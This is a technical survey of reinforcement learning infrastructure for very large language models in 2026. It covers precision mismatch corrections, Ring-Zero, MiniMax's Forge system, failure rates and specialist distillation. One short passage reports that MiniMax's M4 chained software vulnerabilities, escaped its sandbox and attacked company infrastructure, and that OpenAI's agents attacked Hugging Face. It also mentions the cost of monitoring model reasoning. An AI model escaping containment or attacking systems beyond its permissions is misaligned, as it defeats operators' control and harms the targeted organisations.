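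A less resource-intensive option is to use 32 bits only where errors matter most. The last layer scores every possible next token, and the software exponentiates these scores to get probabilities. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a score can change a token's probability by about 6 per cent. MiniMax computed this layer in 32 bits for its M1 model. Tang and colleagues used 32 bits for this layer and part of the attention calculation, which ended sudden jumps in the loss.

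Developers can also combine these measures. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run in which generation and training shared one engine and one set of weights. Different kernels still caused small numerical mismatches, so the developers computed the final scores and the routing in 32-bit precision and replayed the expert choices.

### Generating with 8 or 4 bits

Lower precision speeds up generation but increases the mismatch. At 4 bits, DeepSeek V3's weights take 336 GB, so a copy used for generation would fit on one node of eight H100s instead of the four nodes NVIDIA used with 16-bit weights. Generating each token would also require reading a quarter as much weight data.

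The time saved by 8-bit generation depends on how much of each step is spent generating. Switching to it cut the step time by about 40 per cent in LlamaRL's largest run, but by only 8 per cent in NVIDIA's overlapped run of DeepSeek V3.

Li and colleagues tested whether corrections can make up for the lost precision. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on number puzzles, using 8-bit weights, activations and KV cache during generation. In a second test, they generated in 16 bits but never updated the generating copy during the 40 training steps. One of the corrections was score centring, proposed by Marek and Ryabinin in 2026. The gradients of the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens average to zero when weighted by the trainer's own probabilities, but not when weighted by the generation software's probabilities. This leaves a constant push in the wrong direction, which score centring estimates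 and subtracts. To do so, it needs the generation software to report the probabilities of its 128 most likely tokens at every position.

The table gives accuracy after 40 steps, in per cent. With matching software and fresh weights, the model reached 46.5.

| Correction | 8-bit generation | Stale weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO clipping | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
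| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

For 8-bit generation, simple corrections recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. PPO clipping didn't help because it limits how far the policy moves, not how much the generation and training programs disagree. Clipping also failed with stale weights, but Marek and Ryabinin found that a different version of PPO could train with them.

The test leaves out routers, which could be more sensitive to 8-bit rounding. Work on 4-bit generation is newer. Li and colleagues mention QUADS, which is designed to give the generating and training copies of an MoE model the same 4-bit rounding errors, and QeRL, which treats the errors as useful noise that makes the policy generate more varied answers.

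### Fixing the numbers or correcting the objective

VeXact makes the strongest case for removing the numerical mismatch instead of correcting for it. Corrections act only after generation, can discard useful data, and rely on thresholds that are hard to set without an exact run for comparison. Exact agreement between training and generation also makes other faults easier to find, but it requires identical model code and slower kernels, which gives up some of the speed that made separate generation engines attractive.

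Correcting the objective lets developers keep fast software and low precision, and asynchronous systems need a correction for stale answers anyway. VeXact's own tests give this approach some support. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, truncated importance sampling combined with dropping badly mismatched answers came close to the exact run.

Yu and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison in September 2026. They trained three MoE models on school mathematics, three times with each method. The table gives the average score on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

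| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS, the method proposed by Yu and colleagues, has the highest average for every model, but its lead over the next best is only 0.4 to 0.7 points, about the size of the variation between runs. GSPO came second on the largest model and last on the smallest. Training improved all three models even without a correction, so the comparison shows little about preventing collapse. It also leaves out routing replay, which addresses the main cause of large mismatches in MoE models. Replay and reweighting can be combined,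 and Yu and colleagues present CIS as a way to handle mismatch that remains after such fixes.

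## 2026: Reinforcement learning at a trillion parameters and beyond

By 2026, developers were combining the layouts, asynchronous schedules and mismatch corrections from earlier work in runs on models of a trillion parameters or more. Ring-Zero, the best documented of these runs, used 320 GPUs, less than a third as many as NVIDIA's 2024 PPO run. MiniMax claims to have scaled the same kind of training to 10,000 accelerators. Much of the new engineering deals with agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with outside tools, sometimes for hours.

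### A trillion parameters on 320 GPUs

Tang and colleagues started Ring-Zero from Ling-2.5-1T, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 63 billion of its trillion parameters per token. The "zero" means that reinforcement learning began on the pre-trained model, without supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning. They used Megatron for training, SGLang to generate answers, and AReaL to coordinate the two, all on H200 GPUs.

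An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the 320 GPUs had 45 TB. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, the policy takes 16 TB, and the reference model and one 16-bit generating copy take 2 TB each. That leaves about 25 TB for further generating copies, KV caches and activations. Ring-Zero had no critic, as in GRPO, and compared 16 answers to each question. In tests, a 104-billion-parameter model learned fastest per step with 32 answers per question and fastest per hour with eight, and 16 was the compromise.

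Tang and colleagues limited answers to 4,000 tokens at first and doubled the limit every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. The first stage lasted about 3,600 steps, so only the last 400 or so used the full limit. If every answer had filled its limit, this schedule would have generated about a third as many tokens as a run with the full limit throughout.

At 64,000 tokens, the activations of even a single answer take up a lot of memory, so the trainer also used context parallelism, which splits one text across several GPUs. This complicates attention, because each token needs information from all the tokens before it. Ring attention is the common solution. Each GPU holds a section of the text and passes its keys and values to the next GPU until they have gone all the way round, and every GPU has to wait for the full circuit.

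Ling-2.5 has two kinds of attention layer, and Tang and colleagues replaced the ring differently in each. In layers with ordinary attention, one all-to-all exchange gives each GPU the whole text for a few attention heads, which it can then process alone. The other layers use a form of attention that condenses earlier text into a fixed-size summary, and each GPU sends its summary to all the others at once. The results are mathematically the same as with the ring.

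After the first stage, the model's answers had become long and repetitive, and the mismatch between SGLang and Megatron had grown. Tang and colleagues took the shortest correct answer to each question, had the model cut any redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on the results. This shortened the answers and reduced the mismatch before the next stage.

Much of the length had brought little benefit. In a test of the 104-billion-parameter model, raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made answers nearly twice as long but barely improved the reward. When the format rule was loosely worded, the policy also learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. Generation takes most of the time in many runs, so these faults in the model also slow training.

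Ring-Zero gave one point for a correct answer and one for the right format, and didn't use human preferences as a reward. Fixed rules checked the answers to early problems. Answers to later problems could take several valid forms, so an 80-billion-parameter model compared each one with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong.

The larger model learned faster. It solved 89.1 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the 104-billion-parameter model solved 71.7 per cent after 5,200. But Tang and colleagues ran all their comparisons of algorithms and stability measures on the smaller model, because they lacked the compute to repeat them at a trillion parameters. The large run therefore shows that the recipe can work at that size, but it doesn't show that every part of the recipe is necessary.

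### Models of almost three trillion parameters

Two Chinese open-model developers announced models with well over a trillion parameters in the second half of 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July and published its weights ten days later. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and selects 16 of 896 experts. MiniMax announced M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters, on 3 December. Mediasat, citing Bloomberg, reported that MiniMax hoped to publish the weights within weeks, after safety reviews.

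The table applies the usual byte counts to these sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Memory to train one copy | 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 6.5 TB | 0.8 TB |
| Ling-2.5-1T | 1 trillion | 63 billion | 16 TB | 2 TB |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 43.8 TB | 5.5 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 44.8 TB | 5.6 TB |

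M4 needs about a sixth of Llama's arithmetic per token but almost seven times its memory.

Both models can process a million tokens of context. At that length, the KV cache of Llama 3.1 405B would occupy 516 GB. K3 avoids this because its cache grows with the context in only 24 of its 93 layers, while the other 69 store a fixed-size summary. If each of the 24 layers stores as much per token as a layer of DeepSeek V3, a million tokens take 28 GB.

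MiniMax says the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to an accelerator, was its biggest constraint in developing M4. Its new attention mechanism shrinks the cache to a quarter of its previous size, and another technique moves most of the cache to solid-state drives. The company says the new mechanism processes prompts 4.48 times as fast as its predecessor and generates text eight times as fast.

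These are figures for serving users. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* quotes another from MiniMax's technical report, 1,589 tokens per second on one Huawei Ascend 950DT. Such figures matter for reinforcement learning because rollouts are also inference, so a developer short of the best training chips could generate answers on chips like Huawei's. MiniMax plans to devote half of its computing power to reinforcement learning, according to 72news.ru's *Китайская MiniMax выпустила ИИ-модель M4 на 2,74 трлн параметров* (2026).

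### Waiting for tools

A model solving a maths problem generates one answer and stops, but in an agent task it writes a command, waits for a program or website to respond, reads the result and writes again. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, Nathan Lambert (2026) showed how long this takes at Microsoft AI, using figures from a million rollouts on one day of a production run.

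| Task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

The number of rollouts in progress is the number started per hour times their average duration. If Microsoft's million rollouts had averaged an hour, about 42,000 would have been running at any moment. Agent tasks usually also need sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments with their own files and programs. These require ordinary processors in addition to the GPUs.

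While a tool runs, the GPU can work on other rollouts, but the waiting rollout's KV cache still takes up memory. The system can keep the cache there, move it to slower storage, or delete it and rebuild it when the tool returns. Rebuilding it over many turns takes a lot of compute. If a history grows evenly to 200,000 tokens over 249 turns, reprocessing all of it at every turn adds up to 25 million tokens, 125 times the length of the final text.

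Uneven rollout times are a familiar problem, but agents make it worse because even a rollout with little text can take a long time, for example when it has to wait for a slow test suite. MiniMax reports durations from seconds to hours in a single run.

Agents also have to be contained. According to MiniMax, M4 found and combined several software vulnerabilities during its development, then escaped its sandbox and attacked the company's own infrastructure. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' reasoning took about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored. Lambert lists this overhead among the hidden costs of large runs.

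### Forge

MiniMax built its Forge system for such tasks. MiniMax's February post *Forge* (2026) describes the first version, which trained M2.5. That model belongs to a family of much smaller models than M4. The flagship in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) has 229.9 billion parameters and uses 9.8 billion per token. Histories in Forge reached 200,000 tokens, and the system processed millions of samples a day, though all of Forge's performance figures are MiniMax's own.

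Earlier systems usually treated the agent as part of the training code. Forge puts a gateway between the two. The agent program sends its requests to the gateway as it would to any online model, and the gateway records the exchanges and passes them to a data pool for the trainer. The trainer therefore needs no information about how the agent works, even if the agent deletes or summarises parts of its history. MiniMax says it connected hundreds of types of agent program in this way.

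Forge generates rollouts and trains on them asynchronously, so it needs a rule for which finished rollouts to train on next. Taking them strictly in order makes the trainer wait whenever the next one is slow. But if the trainer takes whichever finishes first, early batches fill with short, easy tasks and the hard ones cluster in later batches, which can destabilise training.

Windowed scheduling is a compromise. Suppose ten rollouts are in the queue, numbered 0 to 9, and the window covers three. The trainer can use 0, 1 and 2 in any order. If 1 and 2 finish quickly but 0 takes two hours, the trainer uses 1 and 2 and then waits for 0, even if 3 to 9 are all complete. Once it has used 0, the window moves on to 3, 4 and 5.

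In MiniMax's example, the window is 30 per cent of the queue, so with 1,000 rollouts the trainer could use up to 299 others before having to wait for the oldest. A wider window keeps the trainer busier but lets the mix of easy and hard tasks drift further from the original. Even with a wide window, the trainer may still have to wait if one rollout takes many hours.

### Merging shared prefixes into a tree

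Agent data contains a lot of repeated text. Each turn begins with most of the previous turn's history, and several rollouts may start from the same prompt. If the trainer treats every turn as a separate sample, it processes the same beginning, or prefix, repeatedly.

Take a prompt P of 20,000 tokens. In one rollout, the agent writes a step A of 2,000 tokens and continues with B, which has 3,000. On a different branch after A, it writes C, with 1,000. A second rollout from the same prompt begins with D, which has 2,000. This gives the trainer four samples:

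| Sample | Contents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, A | 22,000 |
| 2 | P, A, B | 25,000 |
| 3 | P, A, C | 23,000 |
| 4 | P, D | 22,000 |
| Processed separately | | 92,000 |
| Merged | P, A, B, C, D once each | 28,000 |

Forge merges the samples into a tree with P at its root. A and D branch off P, and B and C branch off A. Each token can attend only to text on its own path back to the root, so B can use A and P but not C or D. After the forward pass, Forge separates the branches again and computes the loss for each as usual. In the backward pass, the gradients from all the branches add up in the shared text. The result is mathematically the same as with four separate samples, but the trainer processes 3.3 times fewer tokens.

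MiniMax claims that merging made training 40 times as fast. Such a factor is possible when rollouts have many turns. If a rollout has $n$ turns of equal length and each turn forms a sample with all the earlier ones, merging reduces the number of tokens by a factor of

$$\frac{n(n+1)/2}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

which is 40 for 79 turns and 125 for 249. But that comparison uses a weak baseline. When an agent only adds text to its history, a trainer can already process the whole rollout as one sequence and train on every turn in it. The tree adds most when the agent rewrites its history or when rollouts branch.

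The factor applies only to training, not to the whole step. If training took a quarter of the step time and did not overlap with other work, making it 40 times as fast would shorten the step by 24 per cent.

Forge uses speculative decoding to speed up generation. The model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them in one pass, so it reads its weights fewer times when the predictions are right. MiniMax keeps training the part that makes these predictions, because they would otherwise get worse as the policy changes. Prefill and decoding run on separate machines, since prefill needs mainly arithmetic and decoding needs mainly memory bandwidth. A shared store holds KV caches for the whole cluster. When a rollout resumes, a scheduler compares the wait for the machine that has its cache with the time needed to move the cache to another machine.

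### Ten thousand accelerators

On 4 December 2026, the day after M4's launch was reported, MiniMax introduced the system used to train it. *Forge V2.0* (2026) claims reinforcement learning at 3 trillion parameters, with a context of a million tokens and on the scale of 10,000 accelerators. The 3 trillion is presumably M4's 2.74 trillion, rounded up. If the claim is right, the cluster was about 30 times the size of Ring-Zero's, for a model less than three times as large. It would also be ten times the size of the cluster in NVIDIA's 405-billion-parameter run, with ten times as many parts that can break.

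A rough failure rate comes from Meta, which reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pre-training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. That is one interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours. If failures are independent and equally likely at any time, the chance of at least one within $t$ hours on $G$ GPUs is

$$P = 1 - e^{-Gt/50{,}700}$$

| GPUs | Example | Average time between failures | Chance of a failure within a day |
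|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | Ring-Zero | 6.6 days | 14% |
| 1,008 | NVIDIA's PPO run | 2.1 days | 38% |
| 4,096 | DORA's largest runs | 12 hours | 86% |
| 10,000 | Forge V2.0, as claimed | 5 hours | 99% |

These estimates may be too low for reinforcement learning, which needs more software than pre-training does. At Meta's interruption rate, Ai2's 46-hour run of Tülu 3 405B on 256 GPUs would have had about a one in five chance of being interrupted at all, but Ai2 had to restart it fairly often.

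The effect of a failure depends on where it happens. All the GPUs that train a model must exchange gradients at every update, so if one fails, the others have to stop. The trainer then returns to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimiser state. For M4, the 32-bit weights and Adam's averages take 33 TB.

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in a failure. If saving takes $C$ minutes and failures are $M$ minutes apart on average, a standard approximation for the best interval between checkpoints is $\sqrt{2CM}$ minutes. If half of the 10,000 accelerators train and saving takes one minute, the trainer would fail about every 10 hours and the best interval would be about 35 minutes. Saving and repeated work would each take about 3 per cent of the time, and restarting the software would add to that.

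Generators are easier to recover because each copy of the model works independently. When one fails, the others continue, and the system sends its unfinished rollouts to another copy, which can rebuild the KV caches from the recorded tokens. The failure doesn't affect sandboxes on other machines. If a sandbox fails, the system has to restore it from a saved image or repeat the agent's commands, which may produce different results if a website has changed.

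Dropping the interrupted rollouts would be a small loss overall, but the loss would fall mostly on the longest rollouts. On a copy of the model spread over 64 accelerators, the chance of a failure during a rollout is about 0.004 per cent if it lasts two minutes, 0.2 per cent if it lasts 93 minutes and 3 per cent if it lasts a day.

In an asynchronous system, generators can continue while the trainer restarts, until they reach the staleness limit. If the trainer fails at version 104 and restarts from a checkpoint of version 100, the generators are left with newer weights that the trainer no longer has. Their answers are still usable, since the recorded token probabilities allow the usual correction, but the generators must reload version 100 in full before they can accept sparse weight updates again.

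### Training specialists separately

Developers can limit the effect of failures by avoiding a single huge run. According to Lambert, recipes in 2026 split training among many specialist models. Developers start from one fine-tuned model, train a separate copy with reinforcement learning for each field, such as mathematics or programming, and then distil the copies into one. Lambert traces this method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the later models trained with it. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists this way to train a Korean model of 250 billion parameters.

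In ordinary distillation, the student imitates text that a teacher wrote. Here the student writes the answer itself, and the specialist for that field, the teacher, only computes how likely it would have been to write each token. In a common form, the advantage of a token is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t|x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 1.1 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is −3.0. Every token gets its own signal, so one answer per prompt is enough. This stage uses no critic or reward model. With teachers of the same size, generating, scoring and training take about $10N$ operations per token, slightly less than GRPO's $12N$.

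The method suits a developer whose accelerators are spread over several clusters. Twelve specialists could train on 512 accelerators each, at different sites or on different kinds of chip, with no traffic between them. At Meta's failure rate, each run would fail about every four days, and the other eleven would continue when it did. A single run on all 6,144 accelerators would stop every eight hours. At the end, the developer only has to move twelve sets of weights. For a 250-billion-parameter model, these total 6 TB, which takes 13 hours to transfer even over a 1 Gb/s link. The final distillation still needs a cluster that can train the whole model, with access to all the teachers.

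Training the teachers separately may lose what the fields have in common. No teacher has been trained on a task that combines web research, programming and caution about safety, and the developer must decide which teacher should mark it. A teacher's probabilities may also be poor guidance when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write. This method also does little to push the student beyond its teachers. Tang and colleagues say that distillation in general only passes on existing knowledge, but their distilled 104-billion-parameter model scored 86.2 per cent on AIME 2024, 15 points more than the same model after its own reinforcement learning.

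There is some evidence that training everything together has a drawback too. In Ring-Zero's last stage, Tang and colleagues trained one model to work with three different length limits. Its best mode scored 86.3 per cent on a competition test, down from 90.6 in the previous stage. They blame interference from the shorter modes and a shortage of good long examples.

For M2.5, MiniMax instead mixed reasoning, general questions and agent tasks in a single run, because training on one field after another had made the model worse at earlier ones. Specialist models also avoid this problem because each learns only one field, so MiniMax's experience is an argument against training in sequence, but not necessarily against distillation.

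*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a way to combine specialists using less compute. For its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, the developers trained separate specialists for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged their weights directly into one model. Merging needs no rollouts, but a merged model can lose some of the specialists' skills because their weights changed independently during training. The developers followed the merge with more supervised fine-tuning.

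### Where preferences still enter

Human preferences are one reward among several in these recipes. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how SKT, a Korean telecommunications company, trained a 688-billion-parameter model using reinforcement learning on instruction following, human preferences, tool use and safety together, with a shared set of rewards. The Ling Team had earlier trained Ring-1T on preferences in a separate stage after reasoning.

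MiniMax's M2 series relied mainly on tasks whose results a program can test, such as code in a working environment. Forge added penalties for faults along the way, including mixed languages and badly formed tool calls, and a reward for finishing sooner than other attempts. The speed reward encourages agents to run tools in parallel, but it could also reward luck, since a tool's running time depends partly on how busy the cluster is.

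Some tasks fall between those with checkable answers and those judged by human preference, and another language model grades them. Lambert says that modern training relies heavily on such graders where no program can check the result. Like the generative reward models in Tencent's G-Core, these graders need their own computing power, and they need more of it when agent histories are long.

### Who can still do this

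Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 at Ai2 and now heads Trillium Labs, argued in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. He compared the situation to pre-training at the start of 2023 and said that fixing it would take a lot of funding and commitment.

He cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55 per cent in late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67 per cent to 7 per cent. The figures for the later quarters are projections, and neither company publishes such a breakdown, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

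Chinese developers also face a shortage of chips. 72news.ru reports that new US export rules, which took effect on 19 November 2026, further restricted their remote access to advanced computing. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence expects shortages to squeeze out smaller companies and says MiniMax could suffer.

Ring-Zero is evidence against the most pessimistic reading. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, 320 H200s cost about $23,000 a day, which is a lot for a university but far less than a frontier laboratory spends. The American start-up Arcee spent about $20 million on a 400-billion-parameter open model, roughly half the venture capital it had raised, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. But Ring-Zero was trained only on mathematics, with answers of up to 64,000 tokens. A complete recipe would add many other fields, long agent tasks, sandboxes and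 graders, and developers would also have to pay for failed experiments.

The software is easier to obtain than the hardware. AReaL, the system that coordinated Ring-Zero, is open source and supports Huawei's Ascend chips. Fu and colleagues also provide examples that run on a single machine. K2-Horizon's developers published six models with the whole training process, and recommend the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models for reinforcement learning research.

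Companies can also rent a finished training system. Mistral sells one called Forge, unrelated to MiniMax's Forge, that lets organisations train models on their own data with the methods Mistral's scientists use. aicentral's *Own Your Intelligence* cites a hedge fund that used reinforcement learning to adapt a model to its private programming languages. It also cites an analysis by the research firm Futurum, which found the market real but narrow because customers still need a lot of GPU time and clean data.

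Such services make it cheaper to adapt an existing model to one field, which is a smaller task than the full post-training Lambert has in mind. Small open models are similarly limited for research. A 7-billion-parameter dense model fits on one GPU for generation and has no router, so experiments on it can't reveal the faults that come from splitting a model across nodes or sending tokens to the wrong experts.
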